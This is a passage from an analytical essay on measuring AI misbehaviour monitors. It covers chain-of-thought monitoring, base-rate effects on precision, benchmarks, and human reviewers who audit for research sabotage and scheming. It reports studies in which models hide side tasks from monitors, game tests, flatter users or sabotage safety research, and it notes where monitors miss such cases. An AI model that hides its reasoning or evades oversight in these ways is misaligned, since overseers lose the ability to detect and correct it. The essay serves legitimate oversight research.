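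The adjusted TPR is the most favourable reading of the data. If the cue caused exactly 30 of the 50 answers, all 24 of the monitor's flags could have been on those 30, for a TPR of 80%. But up to 20 of the flags could have been on answers the model would have given anyway, which would leave 4 correct flags out of 30, a TPR of 13%.

### Is the score meant for alarms at all?

Defenders of g-mean² can reply that it is meant to measure how much a model's reasoning reveals, not to predict how a deployed alarm will perform. Lewis-Lim and colleagues use it this way to test whether training a model to reason more briefly makes its reasoning less informative. They had one monitor read the reasoning of three models before and after such training. On medical questions with a misleading cue, the score of one model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 0.87 to 0.62 under the tightest length limit. When the cue was the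 user's own opinion, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even though some wrote 70% less. These comparisons do not depend on the base rate of misbehaviour in the world.

This reply is mostly right, but the score also depends on the monitor's threshold. The sensitive and strict monitors in the table could be the same model reading the same transcripts at two settings. The reasoning would be equally revealing at both settings, yet one scores 0.90 and the other 0.60. A comparison of two models is fair only if the researchers set the threshold the same way for both.

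In a November 2026 study, Yong and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with a version they had trained to have more control over its written reasoning. Each model worked on a main task and a hidden side task, and GPT-5.5 rated the reasoning for evidence of the side task. For each model, they chose the threshold that flagged 5% of runs with no side task. They then measured the false-positive rate on a separate set of such runs, which avoids the error of testing a threshold on the data used to set it.

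The table gives their average scores. The TPR and precision columns assume that the FPR stayed at exactly 5%, which makes 0.95 the highest possible score.

| Model | g-mean² | Implied TPR | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 99% | 0.20% |
| Retrained | 0.68 | 72% | 0.14% |
| Retrained and told to hide the side task | 0.22 | 23% | 0.05% |

This is informative as a comparison between models. The retrained model revealed less even when nobody asked it to hide anything, and a prompt that asked for more open reasoning recovered much of the loss in several tests. But even a monitor with the nearly perfect score of 0.94 would raise about 500 alarms for each true one. Such a monitor could still serve as the first stage of a cascade, since Anthropic's probe passes a similar share of traffic to its second classifier.

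The study doesn't show how much the monitor would catch at an FPR of 0.01%. The ranking of the models might change at that rate, as it did for membership inference attacks. Showing that the FPR is that low would take about 30,000 harmless runs.

### When detection rate and g-mean² disagree

The choice of score can change a study's conclusion. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (August 2026), Duzan and Stickland gave seven reasoning models tasks containing an irrelevant detail that tended to sway the answer. In one task, for example, the user is choosing between two flights and mentions that people have criticised one airline's labour practices. The prompt either hinted at the detail in passing or told the model to act on it without mentioning it. A monitor based on GPT-5 then read the models' reasoning. The researchers told the monitor which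 detail to look for, an advantage no deployed monitor would have.

In the table, the FPR is the share of runs that the monitor flagged although the detail had not changed the answer.

| Task | Form of the detail | TPR | FPR | g-mean² | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two options | Hint | 16.2% | 2.9% | 0.159 | 5.6 |
| Choice between two options | Instruction | 62.3% | 38.7% | 0.487 | 1.6 |
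| Rating out of ten | Hint | 57.4% | 28.1% | 0.486 | 2.0 |
| Rating out of ten | Instruction | 68.5% | 47.4% | 0.496 | 1.4 |
| Hard multiple-choice question | Hint | 18.7% | 8.8% | 0.177 | 2.1 |
| Hard multiple-choice question | Instruction | 60.3% | 25.3% | 0.516 | 2.4 |

Judged by detection rate, models reveal more when they act on an instruction in all three tasks, by 46, 11 and 42 percentage points. Judged by g-mean², the gains are 0.33, 0.01 and 0.34, so the advantage disappears for ratings. The likelihood ratio gives yet another picture. In the choice between two options, an alarm is stronger evidence when the detail was only a hint, although the monitor catches far fewer cases. (A fourth task, writing code, had TPRs of 93% and 94%, but almost every model obeyed the instruction, which left only 15 runs for measuring the FPR.)

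The FPRs are high because a model that declines to follow the instruction often still discusses it in its reasoning, and the monitor counts that as influence. An operator looking for distorted answers would call this a false alarm, but one looking for attempts to distort them would call it a correct detection.

On runs without any planted detail, the monitor's FPR was between 0.2% and 2.9%. These runs correspond to the ordinary prompts in Google's tests, and the runs in the table are the hard negatives. A live monitor's FPR would depend on the mix of these two kinds of run. Low estimates are also uncertain. For the choice between two options, the 0.6% FPR comes from one false alarm in 177 runs, so the true rate could be as high as 3%.

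Duzan and Stickland reran the choice task with hints under four other combinations of judge model and prompt. The five monitors separately caught between 4% and 23% of cases. Together they caught 27%, about half the 53% they would have caught if their misses had been independent. In most of the remaining cases, the hint's influence seems to be missing from the text, so a better monitor would not find it.

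### Miss rates and false alarms in AutoMonitor-Bench

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the two error rates separately. Its test set has 1,505 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, but only one contains misbehaviour, such as insecure code, a wrong answer that flatters the user, or a trick that satisfies the test without doing the task. Only some responses include written reasoning. Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as monitors.

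They give exact figures for four of them, both when the monitor was told to return only a verdict and when it also had to quote its evidence.

| Monitor | Missed, verdict only | FPR, verdict only | Missed, with quotes | FPR, with quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

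Asking for evidence reduced misses in all four cases, but in three of them it also made false alarms much more common. Yang and colleagues suspect that having to produce quotations makes a monitor read too much into harmless text. Across all 22 monitors, those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54), so part of the difference between monitors is only in how readily they flag.

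The highest likelihood ratio in the table is 2.4, for Gemini 2.5 Flash without quotes. On the benchmark, where half of the responses contain misbehavior, about 70% of its alarms are true. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it would raise about 4,200 alarms for each true one.

That estimate is pessimistic for ordinary traffic. The harmless responses are hard negatives, because each answers a request that led to misbehaviour in the response it is paired with. The four monitors are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, since Yang and colleagues mostly used cheap models.

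Training on known misbehaviour didn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on examples of insecure and safe code, which cut its miss rate on insecure code from 59% to zero, with an FPR of 3%. The same monitor then missed 86% of the coding cases in which a model gamed the test. An evaluation on insecure code alone would not have revealed this weakness.

### PreAct-Bench and the 8% base rate

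*PreAct-Bench* tests whether monitors can read the first steps of a plan, each defensible by itself, and predict whether the plan will end in something unethical, such as rigging university admissions for favoured candidates. Half of the 1,000 plans end unethically. The main score, F1, depends on that even split, but the paper also recalculates precision for an assumed base rate of unethical plans.

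Gemma3-27B has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 (0.839 against 0.815) and misses fewer unethical plans (14% against 31%). At a base rate of 8%, however, GPT-5.4 ranks higher on precision, with 100% against Gemma's 35%. From these figures, Gemma's FPR is about 14%, so its g-mean² would be about 0.74, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4. Gemma and GPT-5.4 are thus real counterparts of the imaginary sensitive and strict monitors, and g-mean² is higher for Gemma even though most of its alarms would be false at this base rate.

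The 100% figure is also uncertain. Even if GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms on the 500 ethical plans, its true FPR could be as high as 0.6%. With that FPR, its precision would be 91% at a base rate of 8% and 10% at a base rate of 0.1%.

The benchmark takes its 8% figure from the share of malicious requests among users, which has little to do with how often models misbehave. A rate that high is plausible for minor faults, or for tasks designed to tempt a model, as in AgentDecept. For serious misbehaviour in ordinary work it is probably far too high, though nobody has measured the true rate. If 8% of an agent's plans ended in something unethical, a manager who read 50 of them at random would expect to find four, and would hardly need a monitor to see that the agent was unfit for use.

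The next table shows how much the results depend on the assumption. It uses Gemma and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which misses 27% of unethical plans and has an FPR of about 0.8%.

| Base rate | Precision, Gemma3-27B | Precision, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 35% | 89% |
| 1% | 6% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.9% |

*PreAct-Bench* usefully states a base rate, so a reader who disagrees with 8% can redo the calculation. The reader couldn't do this from g-mean² alone, because a score of 0.60 could come from a monitor with a TPR of 60% and almost no false alarms or from one with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 37%.

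### What developers disclose

In the November 2026 version of their proposal, Davies and Bearman ask AI developers to publish five indicators of how well chain-of-thought monitoring works. Three cover whether qualified outsiders can see the reasoning, whether people can read it, and whether it reflects what the model computed. A fourth, called uplift, is how much a monitor gains from reading the reasoning as well as the model's actions. The fifth, called detection, is the share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor in standard tests.

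The proposal's detection indicator is the miss rate, or 1 − TPR, with no accompanying FPR. A developer whose monitor flagged every run could therefore report a miss rate of zero. Davies and Bearman deliberately leave the choice of tests to developers, partly so that developers can't optimise for one benchmark. Asking for an FPR would still leave them that choice.

Davies and Bearman also audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish, and rated all three as only partly disclosing detection. Their summary of those disclosures mentions monitor performance on several sets of attacks but no false-positive rates. The companies' system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models, may include these rates. A reader would need both the rates and a description of the harmless runs to work out precision.

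Even a correct TPR applies only to the traffic the monitor reads. OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents involved in a hacking incident at the AI company Hugging Face, but the monitor wasn't running at the time. If a monitor with a TPR of 70% covers 80% of runs, it catches 56% of the misbehaviour. Davies and Bearman don't include coverage in their proposal, but they want developers to explain how the tested monitor differs from the one in use.

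### Falling monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Davies and Bearman quote its system card as reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. The card also reports that Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning and has more control over the reasoning it does write. Being able to skip written reasoning matters because that reasoning is most revealing when a model needs it to do the task. In Yong and colleagues' physics tests, the retrained model scored 0.07 below the original on side tasks that required written reasoning and 0.16 below on those that didn't.

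If less of the misbehaviour shows up in the reasoning, the TPR falls while the FPR can stay the same. The next table shows the effect for a million runs with 100 cases of misbehaviour and an FPR of 0.1%. The TPRs are illustrative, not measurements of Astra.

| TPR | True alarms | False alarms | Missed cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 1,000 | 10 | 8.3% |
| 60% | 60 | 1,000 | 40 | 5.7% |
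| 30% | 30 | 1,000 | 70 | 2.9% |

Precision falls almost in proportion to the TPR, because nearly all the alarms are false to begin with. For the same reason, the total number of alarms drops only about 6%, from 1,090 to 1,030, while the number of missed cases rises sevenfold. An operator who tracked only the flag rate could easily mistake the drop for normal variation.

The operator could lower the threshold to catch more. If restoring a TPR of 90% raised the FPR to 1%, the monitor would produce about 10,000 false alarms instead of 1,000, and fewer than one alarm in 100 would be true.

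## The people who review the alarms

After a monitor raises an alarm, someone usually has to decide whether it is real. That reviewer is the last detector in the cascade and also has a TPR and an FPR. If a monitor catches 70% of targets and its reviewers recognise 80% of the ones they see, the two together catch 56%. Axelsson assumed that people lose faith in a device when half of its alarms are false. He had no data on people who read computer alerts, but researchers have since collected some.

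### What analysts mean by a false alarm

Many organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches the network and checks alerts. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such teams and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. Survey respondents' figures varied widely. For example, one found a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts investigated, and another in 50 of every 200.

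Analysts distinguished false alarms from what one of them called benign triggers. A false alarm has no security event behind it, while a benign trigger is legitimate activity that matches what the rule was written to detect. One customer sold a product called a drop table, and every sale set off the SQL injection alarm because "drop table" is also a database command. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the supposed 99% were benign triggers. That may explain why analysts in an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues did not consider false positives a serious problem.

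False alarms and benign triggers both count towards the FPR if the target is an intrusion, and both take up a reviewer's time. A better rule can prevent a false alarm, but recognising a benign trigger often takes knowledge of the organisation. One analyst learned to check a customer's working week after a lack of traffic on a Friday had looked suspicious.

Analysts coped by starting with the tools they trusted, adjusting noisy rules, and writing their own rules that combined several sources. They lost respect for tools that gave no reason for an alarm. Some analysts who worked for outside customers instead passed on many doubtful alarms because they were afraid of missing something. A reviewer's threshold therefore depends partly on who gets the blame for a mistake. The interviews can't show how often these habits led to errors. Most of the centres were in the UK and belonged to security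 companies.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, counts the alerts at a security centre that protects a US supercomputing facility. The centre's network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day for a team of nine. About 49% were benign triggers, at least 27% were failed attacks, and 0.01% were linked to successful attacks.

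If all nine people spent eight hours a day on alerts, at Erbacher's rate of 12 an hour, they would get through 864, or 3.6% of the alerts on a quiet day and 0.6% on a busy one. They don't have to review every alert, because software deals with some automatically and a single attack can cause many. One break-in in 2021 set off about 1,100, and an analyst had to take only one of them seriously. But even perfect reviewers would have missed four of the 11 successful attacks in those years, because the network alerts could not have revealed them.

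### Reviewers' own error rates

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts half an hour to judge six cases from their own centre, two real and four false. The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right and left three blank. They recognised the real cases 19 times out of 24 (a TPR of 79%) and called the false ones real 5 times out of 48 (an FPR of 10%), which gives a likelihood ratio of 7.6. At these rates, if 1% of the alarms reaching the analysts were real, only 7% of the alarms they confirmed would be real.

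These rates are rough, since the TPR is based on two cases. One label is also uncertain, because the study scores the case as a false alarm but a footnote describes it as a true one. If the footnote is right, the TPR falls to 61% and the FPR to 6%. The analysts gave a correct explanation for only 22 of their 60 correct decisions, so many of them could not have shown a colleague why an alarm was real.

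Reviewing AI research for sabotage is much harder. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), one researcher carried out ten AI safety projects honestly and then produced 12 sabotaged versions with misleading conclusions. The researcher stood in for a future AI system that might sabotage research in this way. In 104 audits of 90 minutes each, 25 auditors examined the code, results, logs and final report of one project at a time. They could use AI assistants and run their own experiments with no limit on computing. They knew that each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged.

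The auditors gave each project a probability of sabotage. The next table treats that probability as a detector's score.

| Flag if the probability is at least | Sabotaged cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Likelihood ratio | Precision at a base rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 of 55 (82%) | 36 of 49 (73%) | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 30 of 55 (55%) | 17 of 49 (35%) | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 70% | 12 of 55 (22%) | 10 of 49 (20%) | 1.1 | 1.1% |
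| 90% | 2 of 55 (4%) | 0 of 49 (0%) | – | – |

At that base rate, a flag at the 50% threshold raises the chance of sabotage from 1% to only 1.6%. The 90% threshold produced no false alarms in 49 harmless audits, but with so few audits, the true FPR could be as high as 6%, which is more than the TPR. The AUROC was 0.59, with a margin of error that includes 0.5.

Shenoy and colleagues present the 1.6% as an illustration, because auditors who expected little sabotage would behave differently. An auditor who starts at even odds and ends 90% confident of sabotage has found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. Starting from 1%, the same evidence would bring them to only 8%. To reach 50%, they would need evidence strong enough to move them from even odds to 99%. Well-calibrated auditors would therefore raise far fewer false alarms at a 1% base rate, but they would also catch almost no sabotage.

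The results come from only 22 project records and one saboteur, who already knew what each honest experiment had found. The auditors' experience varied, and they earned no bonus for being right. More practice or better tools might help them. AI auditors may already be somewhat better than humans, with AUROCs of 0.73 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.74 for GPT-6 Astra, but the difference could be due to chance.

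### How people learn to ignore a detector

A reviewer's error rates can also change with experience of the detector. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 46 people in the UK decided from symptoms whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe. For each patient, participants gave an answer, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answer. Everyone judged 60 patients with advice from a system trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and 60 with advice from a system trained mostly on dengue cases, which diagnosed dengue far too often. Both systems were right in exactly half of the cases shown.

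When participants' first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the right answer 55% of the time with the balanced adviser but only 12% with the one that over-diagnosed dengue, a large effect (r = 0.85). When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 58% of the time with the balanced adviser and 75% with the other, a moderate effect (r = 0.40). Participants probably noticed that the second adviser kept giving the same diagnosis and started to discount its advice, even when it was correct.

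They did not discount it completely. Advice from the balanced system multiplied the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by 0.79, while advice from the other multiplied them by about 1.6, twice as much. Over time, participants working with the second adviser also chose dengue more often before seeing its advice. Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as the AI system's bias reinforcing people's neglect of base rates, but acknowledge that anchoring on the advice could explain some of it. Although the instructions described dengue as rare, the patient data contained equal numbers of each disease. Most participants were laypeople, and professional reviewers may react differently.

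A reviewer who sees mostly false alarms could therefore dismiss a true one. Security teams often make such dismissals permanent by writing an exclusion, which stops a rule from raising an alarm in certain circumstances. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules. Its maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions to a rule that was the collection's only one for an attack technique lasted about as long as the others, which suggests that nobody was prioritizing the riskiest exclusions.

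Many of these exclusions are probably right, since a harmless backup program may stay harmless for years. The counts also come from shared rules, not any one company's system. Still, an exclusion lowers the FPR immediately, while any loss of TPR goes unnoticed until an attack gets through.

### What a review budget allows

If N items arrive each day and the reviewers can read B alarms, some alarms will go unread whenever the flag rate exceeds B/N. At 12 alarms an hour, one person can review 96 in an eight-hour day. For a million items a day, that allows a flag rate of just under 0.01%. Google's selected probe flags 0.7% of ordinary prompts, which at that volume would produce 7,000 alarms a day and require 73 reviewers. With one reviewer, 98.6% of the alarms would go unread. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls this share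 the uninvestigated rate. Any account of a monitor should report it alongside the TPR and FPR, because reviewers can't act on alarms they haven't read.

A team with too many alarms can choose which to read. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) recommends ranking alerts by risk and working down the list until time runs out. At one company in the study, a single tool raised 15,060 alerts in a week, which would take about 1,255 hours to review at Erbacher's rate of five minutes per alert. The ranking uses factors such as an alert's severity, its rarity, and whether the same machine has set off several different rules. Across eight datasets it had an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone, though AUROC doesn't show how many attacks are near the top of the list.

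The average time it takes to find one true alarm is the average time per review divided by precision, the share of alarms that are true. Uetz and colleagues cite a company whose "true positive rate" rose from 7% to 33% after it adopted risk-based alerting. If that rate is precision, as seems likely, the company's analysts went from reviewing about 14 alarms for each true one to about three.

Finding a true alarm is only useful if the reviewer recognises it, so the cost per recognised case is

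cost per catch = cost of a review / (precision × reviewer's TPR)

The last column of the next table uses the sabotage auditors' TPR of 55%.

| Precision | 5-minute reviews, perfect reviewer | 90-minute reviews, perfect reviewer | 90-minute reviews, TPR of 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes | 3 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 10% | 50 minutes | 15 hours | 27.5 hours |
| 1% | 8.3 hours | 150 hours | 275 hours |
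| 0.1% | 83 hours | 1,500 hours | 2,750 hours |

How reviewers divide their time also matters. In the sabotage study, three auditors reporting after 30 minutes each together found 39% of the most important planted flaws, while one auditor reporting after 90 minutes found 25% (partial diagnoses count as half). This comparison assumes that someone can tell which of the three reports is right.

### Is one confirmed case worth a hundred reviews?

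A scheming detector is arguably worth running even at a precision of 1%, because a single confirmed case would give researchers a real example to test their detectors on and might change how a developer trains or deploys its models. At 90 minutes a review, reading 100 alarms takes 150 hours, about a month of one person's work. Reading 300 takes 450 hours and gives a 95% chance of finding at least one real case. A large AI company can easily afford that, and by Ulvila and Gaffney's cost formula, the reviews should be worthwhile if a case is worth more than they cost.

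The weak point is the reviewers' ability to confirm alarms. If 300 alarms included three real cases and the reviewers were as accurate as the sabotage auditors, they would flag one or two of the real cases and 103 of the harmless ones. The operator would have a shorter list but still wouldn't know which entries were real. To be 90% sure of a case that began with a 1% chance of being real, a reviewer needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 891. The ratio was 1.6 for the auditors' flags and 7.6 for the SOC analysts' decisions.

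Stronger evidence may be available for AI agents than for the human saboteur. A developer can rerun an agent many times from the same starting point, change what it knows or stands to gain, and see whether its behaviour changes the way a scheming agent's would. This would take longer than 90 minutes, so it is practical only for a short list of promising cases, and it might not work on an agent that recognises the test. Finding a mistake in the agent's work would not be enough to show scheming, because honest research contains mistakes too.

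The 1% precision is also only an assumption. If one run in a million involves scheming, a detector with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 0.1% would have a precision of 0.07%, and finding one real case would take about 2,100 hours even with perfect reviewers. If no scheming occurs, the search will never succeed, and weak reviewers make it hard to establish that there is none to find. Reviewers with a TPR of 55% would have a 19% chance of finding no real case in 300 alarms even if precision were 1%. They would have to read about 550 alarms to reduce that chance to 5%.

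The argument therefore justifies a search with a fixed budget and a plan for confirming what it finds, but it is a much weaker reason to keep a permanent queue of alarms. The first confirmed case would be worth far more than the twentieth, while each review would take about as long. Reviewers who dismiss 99 alarms out of 100 for months may also get worse at recognising the real one. If their TPR fell from 55% to 20%, the reviewing time per catch at 1% precision would rise from 275 hours to 750. An operator could check for this by secretly adding known cases to the queue and counting how many the reviewers recognise, though staged cases may be easier to spot than real scheming.
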